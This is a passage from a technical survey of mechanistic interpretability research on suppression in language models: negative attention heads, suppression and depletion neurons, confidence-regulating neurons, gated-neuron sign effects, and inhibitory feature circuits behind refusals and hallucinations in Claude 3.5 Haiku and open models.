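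The pattern is absent from GPT-2, where much of the detailed evidence on circuits comes from. Direct logit attribution may therefore be less reliable in newer models than experience with GPT-2 suggests. The size of the error is unknown, because the similarities are between whole vectors, not between their effects on particular logits.

### Circuits without their negative parts

Researchers often judge a circuit by its *faithfulness*, or how well it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. A circuit is *complete* if it includes everything important, even components that make the model do worse. A method that keeps only helpful components can't produce a complete circuit if the model also has harmful ones.

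A faithfulness score may reveal little about suppression in a circuit. Wang and colleagues' name circuit reaches 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, and 114% without its two negative name movers. Leaving out these heads looks like an improvement if a higher score is better, but if the aim is to match the model, the two circuits are almost tied, since the first is 13% too low and the second 14% too high.

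*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, therefore uses two measures. Both use a curve showing how strongly circuits of increasing size prefer the right answer, relative to the full model. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under this curve, so it rewards finding helpful components. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises a circuit for doing either better or worse than the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CMD for explaining the model's full algorithm, including undesirable behaviour.

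The two goals can lead to very different circuits. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, report CPR scores on the name task of about 2.5 for GPT-2 small and 5.5 for Gemma 2 2B. On average, the circuits prefer the right name that many times as strongly as the full models do. They may identify the components that help, but they describe the models' behavior poorly.

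*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) ranks connections by the absolute value of their scores, which is one way to keep negative components. Nikankin and colleagues found that this can select too many negative connections, so they reserved part of each circuit for the strongest positive connections and filled the rest by absolute value. On validation data, this reduced GPT-2 small's CMD on the name task from 0.041 to 0.022, but it made some other model and task combinations worse, and the share reserved for positive connections had to be tuned for each combination.

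The sign of a connection's score can change with the sample of prompts. When Nikankin and colleagues resampled the prompts for the name task, 9.1% of GPT-2 small's connections scored positive in some samples and negative in others. Filtering out connections with inconsistent scores improved CPR but more than doubled CMD, to 0.097, so some of the discarded connections evidently matter for reproducing what the model does.

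Backup heads cause a different kind of omission. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares them to an OR gate, which is on if either of two inputs is on. A faithful circuit needs only one input, so a search for a small circuit tends to discard the other. Most methods start from a normal run and corrupt one component at a time, which misses these alternatives. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring components finds them but can miss components that work only together, so the paper combines the two procedures.

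A common test of completeness also penalises circuits for including harmful suppressors. It removes the circuit from the model and checks whether performance collapses, but removing a harmful suppressor improves performance. Wang and colleagues' stricter test requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to any further removal, but there are too many possible removals to check them all. Researchers also cannot rely on faithfulness to pick the best of several circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same discovery method and found that faithfulness could favour the one that performed worse on new prompts.

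### Better measurements

Holding later components fixed, or removing several at once, can reveal what a single ablation hides. Take the copying head from the start of this section, and compare the later suppressor with a backup head that is normally silent but adds 1.4 when the copying head is missing:

| Intervention | Fall in logit with the suppressor | Fall in logit with the backup |
|---|---|---|
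| Ablate the copying head | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ablate it but hold the later head's output fixed | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ablate both heads | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The first intervention gives the same result in both cases. The second, a path-specific ablation, recovers the copying head's direct effect. Only joint ablation distinguishes the two cases, because it removes the backup's help in one and has no suppression left to remove in the other. Both numbers for the suppressed head are correct, since 2.0 measures what the head writes and 0.6 measures how much the logit depends on the head once the suppressor has responded.

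Both methods have drawbacks. Holding a suppressor fixed makes it oppose a prediction that no longer exists, a state that may never occur in normal use. Joint ablation requires choosing which components to remove together, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. Edin and colleagues approximate joint removal of attention scores in a single gradient calculation by flattening the softmax and holding the normalisation factor constant. Their method achieved the best results on the *MIB* benchmark, but it doesn't address backup heads in later layers.

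The choice of replacement also affects ablation results. Replacing an output with zero can greatly shorten the residual stream, so Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation factor. Mean ablation can disturb some heads more than others. Ahmad and colleagues calculated where it puts two name movers on their scale. It fell outside the range from the normal value to the reversed one on 40% of prompt pairs for head 9.6, compared with 8% for head 9.9. The difference between the two heads' ablation scores therefore partly reflects how much the ablation changed each head's output. Trying several replacements can reveal this problem, but agreement between them doesn't rule out self-repair, since a suppressor may respond to all of them. Varying the signal in steps gives more information but requires matched prompts with opposite answers.

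*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* recommends running direct logit attribution on prompts with different correct answers, so that constant contributions like head 0.2's cancel out. It also recommends checking the results against ablation.

Researchers often need to know only whether a component belongs in a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial self-repair often won't change the answer. A wrong answer is more likely for borderline components and for heads like 11.10, whose removal makes little difference as long as head 10.7 is working.

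## Do individual neurons suppress as well as promote?

Some of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda found came from neurons that lower the correct token's logit. Earlier studies had mostly overlooked such neurons because they looked only at the tokens whose logits each neuron directly raises the most.

### Neurons that write against tokens

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) also looked at the bottom of the list. They studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron adds either nothing or a positive multiple of its output vector. They ran the models on more than 5 million tokens of text and searched the first half of each network for *token detectors*, neurons that respond to the current token whatever came before it. A token detector had to activate at least 95% of the time when one of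 up to five tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather".

More than 80% of the token detectors write a vector that points away from the tokens that trigger them. For example, one neuron in layer 5 detects "weather", promotes "patterns" and "conditions", and suppresses "weather". Another detects "school", promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", and suppresses "school". The same write therefore helps predict the next word and removes the current one.

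Voita and colleagues argue that the model explicitly deletes the current token's identity as it builds a prediction of the next one, whereas others had assumed that later additions outweigh it. The neurons might instead counteract the tendency of models with tied embeddings, such as OPT, to repeat the current token. A vector that points against "school" would both remove the token's identity and discourage its repetition, so we can't tell from the weights which effect made the neurons useful.

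Suppression is also common near the output. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied five versions each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, trained from different random starting weights. They computed each neuron's effect on every logit and classified neurons by the shape of the resulting distribution:

- *Prediction neurons* raise a few related tokens and leave the rest almost unchanged, so the distribution has a long positive tail.
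- *Suppression neurons* have a long negative tail. One of them lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- *Partition neurons* shift most of the vocabulary. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

In GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become steadily more common from about the middle of the network, until the balance suddenly shifts towards suppression neurons at the very end. The same pattern appears in all five versions of the model and in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which don't have tied embeddings. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the late MLP layers first promote candidate tokens and then suppress some of them.

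Gurnee and colleagues also noticed that suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token is in the set they suppress. They suggest that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but uncertain. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years is useful only where the model might predict a year, and a year often does follow in such places. Many prediction and suppression neurons deal with the same tokens, and if their errors are somewhat independent, their sum could be a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them provides. Head 10.7 improves calibration in a similar way, but for the neurons the evidence is only a correlation between their activity and the next token.

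Neurons with these roles recur across separately trained versions of the same model. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron *universal* if other versions of the model contain a neuron that activates on nearly the same text. They compared activations over 100 million tokens and found that about 1% of neurons in GPT-2 medium and 4% in GPT-2 small are universal. In the later layers, almost all of the universal neurons are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training and found that they are also stable. Between steps 100,000 and 300,000, more than 90% of those in layers 10 and 11 stayed universal.

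### Neurons that lower confidence or quiet a head

A neuron can also weaken a prediction without directly lowering any particular token's logit. Neuron 23.945 in GPT-2 medium (neuron 945 in layer 23) has some of the largest weights in the model, yet its direct effect on the logits varies less from token to token than any other neuron's. Training penalised large weights, so these would probably have shrunk if the neuron did nothing.

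Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that acts through the final rescaling of the residual stream. The neuron writes a long vector that is nearly perpendicular to the unembedding directions. This lengthens the stream, so the model divides it by a larger factor. If the factor doubles, logits of 3, 2 and 0 become 1.5, 1 and 0. The top token's probability falls from 0.71 to 0.55, but the tokens keep the same order. Researchers call this an *entropy neuron* because it raises the entropy of the prediction.

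To test this, the team fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly large values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. For the entropy neuron, the rescaling factor and the entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. Neuron 22.2882 writes in almost the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886) and has the opposite effect, presumably because it cancels part of the same component and shortens the residual stream vector. Gurnee and colleagues also saw cases where higher activation of the entropy neuron lowered the entropy, so the mechanism may be more complicated in normal use.

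*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examined entropy neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia 410M and described a second type, *token frequency neurons*. These move the model's prediction towards or away from the distribution of tokens in text overall. That distribution is a sensible fallback when the context is uninformative, and the model's predictions are closer to it when the model is less confident. Moving towards it suppresses rare words and promotes common ones like "the". Blocking the direction that represents token frequency reduced the effect of five such neurons on the loss, so at least part of their effect depends on that direction.

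Other neurons suppress whole attention heads. GPT-2's heads often give all their attention to the first token of the text, from which they write little. For the median head in GPT-2 medium, the vector that the head would write from that position is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. Attention weights sum to one, so a head that attends more to the first token writes less from the other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons whose output increases attention to the first token. When they removed the output of neuron 4.3594 from the input of head 5.0, the head attended less to the first token and wrote a longer vector. The neuron therefore suppresses the head by redirecting its attention to a token from which it writes little. Direct logit attribution would miss this effect, as it misses the effect of the S-inhibition heads.

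### Two readings and one output

OPT and GPT-2 have simple neurons with one set of input weights. Llama, Qwen, OLMo and most other recent models use *gated* neurons, which read the stream twice. The most common version is SwiGLU:

$$a = \text{Swish}(g)\cdot u, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x, \quad u = w_{\text{in}}\cdot x, \qquad \text{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

The neuron then adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. The first reading, $g$, works as a gate. Swish leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns large negative values into almost zero. Between these extremes, its output falls slightly below zero, with a minimum of about −0.28 when $g$ is about −1.3. The second reading, $u$, is linear, so it can be large and positive or large and negative. Google's Gemma models use a similar function in place of Swish.

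There are four possible combinations of signs. The examples use $g = 2$ or $-1$ and $u = 3$ or $-3$.

| Gate reading $g$ | Linear reading $u$ | Activation $a$ | Direction added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1.76 × 3 = 5.3 | $w_{\text{out}}$ |
| Positive | Negative | 1.76 × (−3) = −5.3 | $-w_{\text{out}}$ |
| Negative | Positive | −0.27 × 3 = −0.8 | $-w_{\text{out}}$ |
| Negative | Negative | −0.27 × (−3) = 0.8 | $w_{\text{out}}$ |

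A negative activation adds the opposite of the output vector, which may well promote a token. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) give the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron promotes "John" on two prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. When its gate is open, its activations are always negative, so it adds in the direction of $-w_{\text{out}}$, which promotes "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

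The shape of the output weights distinguishes suppression neurons from prediction neurons in GPT-2, but not for gated neurons like Llama's. The output vector of Llama's "John" neuron points away from "John", although the neuron promotes the name. Reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ would turn a negative tail into a positive one without changing what the neuron does. To tell whether a gated neuron suppresses a token, one also needs the signs of its activations on real text.

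Some gated neurons both promote and suppress. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo that can do either to the word "when". Its gate opens if the residual stream doesn't already favour "when". If the stream favours other words about time, the neuron's activation is negative and promotes "when", but if the stream doesn't favour those words either, the activation is positive and suppresses "when" further.

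The same caution applies to claims about whole behaviours. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) selects neurons for steering a model if their average activation is positive on correct reasoning and negative on incorrect reasoning, or the reverse. It interprets these reversals as evidence that the neurons actively support or suppress valid reasoning. The reversals show that the neurons distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning, but the neurons may only be responding to a mistake that other components made. What a neuron adds also depends on its output vector, not just the sign of its activation.

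### Neurons that deplete what they detect

Comparing a neuron's output with its own inputs avoids the problem with signs. If $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ both change sign, the cosine similarity between them stays the same. Gerstner and Schütze used this similarity to sort every MLP neuron in 12 models with gated neurons, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. They counted two vectors as aligned if their cosine similarity was above 0.5 and as opposed if it was below −0.5. This gives six classes:

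| Output compared with $w_{\text{in}}$ | Output also along $w_{\text{gate}}$, in either direction | Output not along $w_{\text{gate}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposed | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Neither | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

*Depletion* neurons write against the direction they read, much as Elhage and colleagues had suggested for neurons that free space in the stream. A simplified conditional depletion neuron shows how this works. Suppose its linear weights read a direction $d$ of length one, its output vector is $-d$, and the stream contains $c\,d$. If we ignore the rescaling before the MLP layer, the amount of $d$ left afterwards is

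$$c - \text{Swish}(g)\,c = \left(1 - \text{Swish}(g)\right)c$$

When Swish($g$) is 0.5, the neuron removes half of the stream's component $c$ along $d$. Suppose $d$ stands for the word "review". If $c$ is positive, the neuron lowers the score of "review", and if $c$ is negative, it raises it. Depletion thus suppresses a direction, which can lower or raise a token's score. When the gate reading $g$ is slightly negative, Swish($g$) is also negative, and the neuron makes $c$ larger in magnitude.

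Conditional enrichment is by far the most common class after orthogonal output, especially in the early-middle layers. The few depletion neurons are mostly in the last layers. Some models, such as OLMo, also have many conditional depletion neurons somewhat earlier. In all 12 models, the median similarity between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland", and that the late ones remove information that isn't needed for the prediction. They hadn't yet tested either idea by ablation.

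This order differs from older models. In GPT-2, neurons with nearly opposite input and output weights are mostly in the first quarter of the network, and OPT's token detectors are early too. In both kinds of model, though, opposing weights are associated with frequent activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all of GPT-2's most frequently active neurons have nearly opposite input and output weights. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) reports a similar correlation in OLMo, where the more a neuron's output opposes its linear input, the more often its gate is open. So depletion seems to be frequent and routine, not a response to rare words.

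Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to show examples of text for each of the four sign combinations. One of its examples is neuron 31.9634, a depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo. Its output vector points towards "again", and both of its reading vectors point away from it. Since the two reading vectors are similar, one would expect the readings to have the same sign most of the time. In fact, on about 20 million tokens of text, the commonest combination by far was a positive gate reading with a negative linear reading:

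| Gate, linear | Share of tokens | Effect on "again" | Where the activation is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, − | 67.7% | Lowers it | Before words like "meanwhile", "instead" and "later" |
| −, − | 17.3% | Raises it | Where "again" is right or plausible, as after "once" |
| +, + | Together about 15% | Raises it | No clear pattern |
| −, + | | Lowers it | No clear pattern |

In the first case, the neuron may be stopping the model from predicting "again" where a similar adverb belongs. In the second, the stream already favours "again" and the neuron strengthens it, which is the opposite of what its weights suggest. A search for the largest positive and negative activations would have missed the second case, because the gate factor keeps the activations there small.

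This neuron may not be typical. Gerstner and Schütze chose their examples because they have clear effects on a few tokens, and all of them are in the last few layers. Their 2025 paper describes this neuron with both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ negated, which swaps the signs in the second half of each label but doesn't change the neuron's behaviour.

### Is the negative side of the gate important?

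Researchers often treat Swish as if it were ReLU, which would make the two combinations with a negative gate irrelevant. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) tested this in several families of models. It focused on neurons whose gate readings are distributed very differently from the usual bell curve, and called them *Wasserstein neurons* after a measure of the distance between distributions. The experimenters set only the negative gate readings of a few such neurons in each layer to zero, so the neurons wrote nothing in those cases and otherwise worked as usual.

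The models became considerably worse at predicting text, and their scores on two grammar tests fell sharply. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* also reports that applying the same treatment to a much larger set of other neurons, enough to damage text prediction equally, left grammar largely intact but did more harm on tests of other abilities. The first intervention is therefore unlikely to have simply damaged the models in general. The neurons it targeted seem to use different negative values to tell apart similar inputs, especially function words such as determiners and prepositions.

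These results show that negative gate readings are useful, but not that they are used for suppression. When the gate reading is negative, the neuron can add or subtract its output vector, depending on the linear reading. Negative gate readings also complicate the idea of activation inhibition, because an input that pushes the gate slightly below zero reverses the sign of what the neuron writes instead of silencing it, as it would a ReLU neuron. The neuron falls nearly silent only when the gate reading is strongly negative.

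### One job for each sign?

If a neuron does one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, a researcher who mixes the two will think the neuron has several unrelated jobs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) therefore counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two *poles*. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that proposes studying neurons directly instead of through learned dictionaries. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

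Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on which activations are weak enough to ignore. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The estimate also doesn't measure how many neurons suppress, since a pole whose one job is to lower "again" counts the same as a pole whose one job is to raise it. Each pole also combines two rows of the table of signs. The positive pole of OLMo's "again" neuron is interpretable only when both of the neuron's readings are negative.

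Shone and Dunlap examined neurons' outputs on particular inputs and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is compatible with a neuron having quite different effects at its two poles, because it can't be at both at the same time. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), compares a neuron to a steering vector that the context switches on. For gated neurons, the context also determines the vector's sign.

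Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons, or experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later components came from the top 3% of its activations and the bottom 3%, the negative extreme. A description based only on the texts that activate a neuron most positively would therefore leave out part of what it does.

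Tigges and colleagues also report that they restored the pruned model's reasoning using *double-negative* activations, in which both readings are negative. These activations are positive but usually small, because the gate factor is never below −0.28, so a rule that keeps only the strongest activations will discard most of them. If reasoning depends on them, average loss is a poor guide to what the discarded activations were doing. Such a dependence would also fit the grammar results, where small activations from the negative side of the gate mattered a great deal.

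Other researchers soon objected that the result is less clear-cut across models of different sizes. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models (those that aren't mixtures of experts), by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

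The 7.8% of activations that Tigges and colleagues kept also excludes an expert that is active on every token, which they didn't prune. Counting that expert, inneratom-ai found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule and needs 12% if all neurons are ranked together.

The study gives good reason to doubt that a few neurons are enough to explain a large model's prediction. But it ranks neurons by the strength of their activations and doesn't compare positive with negative ones, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim that each pole has one main function. Removing only the negative activations, or only those that lower a logit, would test suppression more directly.

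### How many neurons suppress?

There is no single figure for the share of neurons that suppress, because the studies define suppression differently and most examined only part of a model. The shares below are calculated from the counts in those studies.

| What counts as suppression | Where | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron detects a particular token and writes against it (Voita and colleagues) | OPT 66B | About 0.2% |
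| The neuron lowers a small set of tokens and is universal (Gurnee and colleagues) | GPT-2 medium and small | Less than about 1% and 4% |
| The output clearly opposes the linear input, with a cosine below −0.5 (Gerstner and Schütze) | Llama-3.2-3B | Less than 5% |
| The output opposes the linear input at all, with a cosine below 0 (Gerstner and Schütze) | Last layers of 12 gated models | More than half |

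More than 80% of the 5,351 token detectors in the largest OPT model suppress the tokens that trigger them. These neurons are about 0.2% of the model's 2.4 million, a low share mainly because the definition of a token detector is so narrow. The share of neurons that are universal is only an upper limit on the share that are universal suppression neurons, since universal neurons also include prediction neurons and many others. Many suppression neurons may not be universal, and for those Gurnee and colleagues give the trend across layers but no total.

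Two of Gerstner and Schütze's results limit how many of Llama's neurons can be depletion neurons. About 25% of its neurons write along a direction they read, and more than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. Both kinds of depletion, ordinary enrichment and proportional change therefore make up less than 5% of all neurons combined. But the cutoff of −0.5 excludes a great many neurons in the last layers whose outputs only mildly oppose their inputs. Together, these could remove as much from the residual stream as a few clear depletion neurons.

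For gated neurons, it makes more sense to count suppressing activations than suppressing neurons. OLMo's "again" neuron suppresses "again" on at least 67.7% of tokens and promotes it on at least 17.3%, so calling it a suppressor or a promoter leaves out part of what it does. Counting these activations for every neuron, weighted by how much each changes the logits, would give an estimate of how much suppression neurons perform. GLUScope's data already include the frequency and average size of each sign combination for every neuron in OLMo, but the estimate would also require measuring the effects on the model's predictions.

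## How do features keep other features from activating?

In activation inhibition, one component suppresses another's activation. This differs from acting directly on the model's answer, as a neuron does when it lowers the logit of "again". Much of the evidence for activation inhibition comes from attribution graphs, in which an edge between two features can be negative.

### How an edge gets a minus sign

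Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's MLP layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For each prompt, they also froze the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The input to a feature $t$ is then a plain sum, and each term in the sum is an edge:

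$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}, \qquad A_{s\to t} = a_s\,\left(e_t^\top P\, d_s\right)$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, $d_s$ is the direction it writes (its decoder vector), and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads (its encoder vector). The matrix $P$ carries what the source writes to the target, either directly along the residual stream or through attention heads.

Suppose a source feature at the word "Jordan" has an activation of 4. An attention head at the last position gives that word half of its attention, and the head's OV circuit turns the source's decoder vector into (−2, 1). The target feature's encoder vector is (1, 0.5). The dot product of the two is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. The attention weight halves this to −0.75, and multiplying by the source's activation gives an edge of −3. If the target's other edges add up to 5, this one lowers its input to 2. The features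 use the JumpReLU activation function, which sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. With a threshold of 2.5, the target's activation drops from 5 to 0.

Activations and attention weights are never negative, so a negative contribution to the target has to come from the directions that the features and heads read and write. The target activates only when its input exceeds a threshold, so the sign is more than a labelling convention, and a negative contribution can keep the target from activating. If the target is a logit instead of a feature, the same calculation describes a negative write, which lowers the logit.

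The edges describe the transcoder, which only approximates the model. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%. Researchers therefore treat an edge as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

### A refusal that is on by default

The best-studied case of inhibition between features affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines because it lacks the information. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. It responded with an apology that it could find no definitive record of him. When given only the start of a sentence about his sport, outside the chat format, it guessed pickleball. The model therefore still has a tendency to guess, which something in the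 chat format overrides.

The attribution graph points to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant excite them directly, so they are on by default. "Unknown name" features, which also seem to come on by default whenever a name appears, excite them further. Features related to sport push the model to name a sport, but it still refuses.

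When the same question is about Michael Jordan, the model gives the answer "Basketball" a probability of 99.9%. The "can't answer" and "unknown name" features are at most 10% as active as they were for Batkin. Features for Michael Jordan activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features. Both this group and the Jordan features have negative edges to the "can't answer" features.

A plausible reason for this arrangement is that a model can learn to recognise Michael Jordan but can't learn a separate feature for everyone missing from its training data. It is simpler to treat every name as unknown by default and cancel that default when a familiar name appears.

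To test the circuit, the researchers set each group of features to a multiple of its baseline activation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports these results:

| Prompt | Change | Likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Start of a refusal 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" at +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, start of a refusal 9% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" at −20× | Chess 88%, start of a refusal 1% |
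| Batkin | "Can't answer" at −10× | Chess 39% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" at −20× | Opening bracket 91%, leading to words like "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" at +20× | Start of a refusal 54%, basketball 34% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" at +20× | Basketball 99% |

Most of these results fit the circuit. Turning off the refusal doesn't give the model any knowledge about Batkin, so it names a sport more or less at random. The result in the last row doesn't fit, because strengthening the "unknown name" features should have excited the "can't answer" features and produced a refusal.

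The size of the changes is another reason for caution. A feature's activation can't normally be negative, so setting it to −20× reverses what it writes. In the worked example, silencing the source would remove an edge of −3 and restore the target's input to 5. Setting the source to −20× would change the edge to +60 and raise the input to 65. The Jordan experiment therefore supports a connection with the predicted sign, but it doesn't show that the model would hesitate if it merely lost the normal inhibition. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they needed very strong interventions and conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

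The researchers give most weight to changes in the model's output. Their method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. A drop in the activation of the "can't answer" features may therefore be weaker evidence than a change in the model's answer.

### When the inhibition misfires

This circuit may explain some hallucinations, in which a model makes up an answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers behind the study, it apologised and said it couldn't confidently name one.

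For Batson, the "can't answer" features were active and the "known answer" features were not. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features at +5×, the model said Batson had written several papers but that it couldn't cite a title. At +15×, it described him as an American author famous for "The Batson Principle", a book it had made up.

For Karpathy, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active without intervention. Inhibiting them strongly raised the "can't answer" features and eventually produced a refusal. The model continued to describe Karpathy as the author of numerous influential papers, so it still recognised him. On this account, a familiar name switches off the default refusal even when the model doesn't know the requested fact, and the model then gives the most plausible answer it can.

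The evidence for this explanation is one natural hallucination and a set of strong interventions. The "known answer" features were much weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so other inputs may have helped suppress the refusal. Features representing Jordan directly inhibit the "can't answer" features, and features representing Karpathy might do the same.

### Evidence from open models

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Increasing the unknown-entity feature made the chat version refuse almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. The "unknown name" features did not produce this result in Haiku. Removing the unknown-entity feature's direction from Gemma's weights greatly reduced refusals. Increasing the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly, though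 it could induce a hallucination.

The features came from the base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, but they also worked in the chat model. Fine-tuning may therefore have connected refusal to a signal that already existed. The refusal rates support the idea that such signals control whether a model answers, but they can't show that the known-entity feature inhibits the unknown-entity one. To test that, researchers need to measure one feature while changing the other.

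Several groups have rebuilt the graph method for open models, including Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B, GPT-2 and a small Llama. In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues reported that this work had reproduced many of the original findings, although the mechanisms in small models were often less interesting. They also warned that each graph describes a single prompt, and that the transcoder's errors are often too large for researchers to trace the important steps. A negative edge in one graph is therefore weak evidence that one feature generally inhibits another.

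### Other negative edges

Inhibition also affects how Haiku refuses requests. Mixing bleach and ammonia produces a toxic gas, so the model declines to write an advertisement for cleaning with both. It starts with a standard apology rather than a warning because features for the assistant persona and for refusal inhibit its features for warning the user. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features that represent the conversation format, the model immediately told the user in capital letters not to mix the two. They suggest that this inhibition comes from training that strongly favoured the apology.

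A feature can also raise a token's score by inhibiting another feature that lowers it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for an English quotation had only a weak and mixed direct effect on the features that produce "large" in English. But one of the quotation features had its strongest negative edge to a feature that promotes the word for "large" in Romance languages and lowers it in other languages, especially English. Inhibiting that feature therefore helps the English word.

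Competing answers can also suppress each other. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the start of a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "basketball" with a probability of 65%. The features related to basketball favoured that answer in two ways, through positive edges to the logit of "basketball" and negative edges to the logit of "football".

In Haiku's late layers, Lindsey and colleagues often found features that activate just before the model outputs a particular token and strongly lower that token's logit. One lowers the logit of "Austin" when the model is about to name the capital of Texas. Another lowers the logit of "rabbit" at the end of a rhyming line, though it raises those of the fragments "ra" and "bit". These features resemble the late suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the features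 regulate confidence, but they don't know exactly what the features do or why they are so common.

### Finding inhibited features by comparing prompts

A graph normally contains only active features, so a fully inhibited one doesn't appear. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a person the model knows and one about a person it doesn't, and keeping the features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. Researchers can then add an inactive feature to the graph by hand and calculate its edges, because its input is a sum even when that sum is below the threshold.

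The comparison alone doesn't establish inhibition. A feature might be active for Batkin and inactive for Jordan just because nothing excites it on the Jordan prompt. Here, both reduced excitation and inhibition seem to play a part. On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" features get less excitation from the "unknown name" features, and they also have negative edges from the "known answer" features. Researchers need the edges to distinguish these two causes.

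Researchers also have to guess which prompts to compare. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search: ablating active features one at a time and checking which inactive features then activate.

Studying the connections between features across all prompts might seem to avoid the problem. But every pair of features has some weight between them through the shared residual stream, even if the two never occur in the same text. To filter out these meaningless connections, Ameisen and colleagues rescale each weight $V_{st}$ by how strongly the two features are active together:

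$$V'_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

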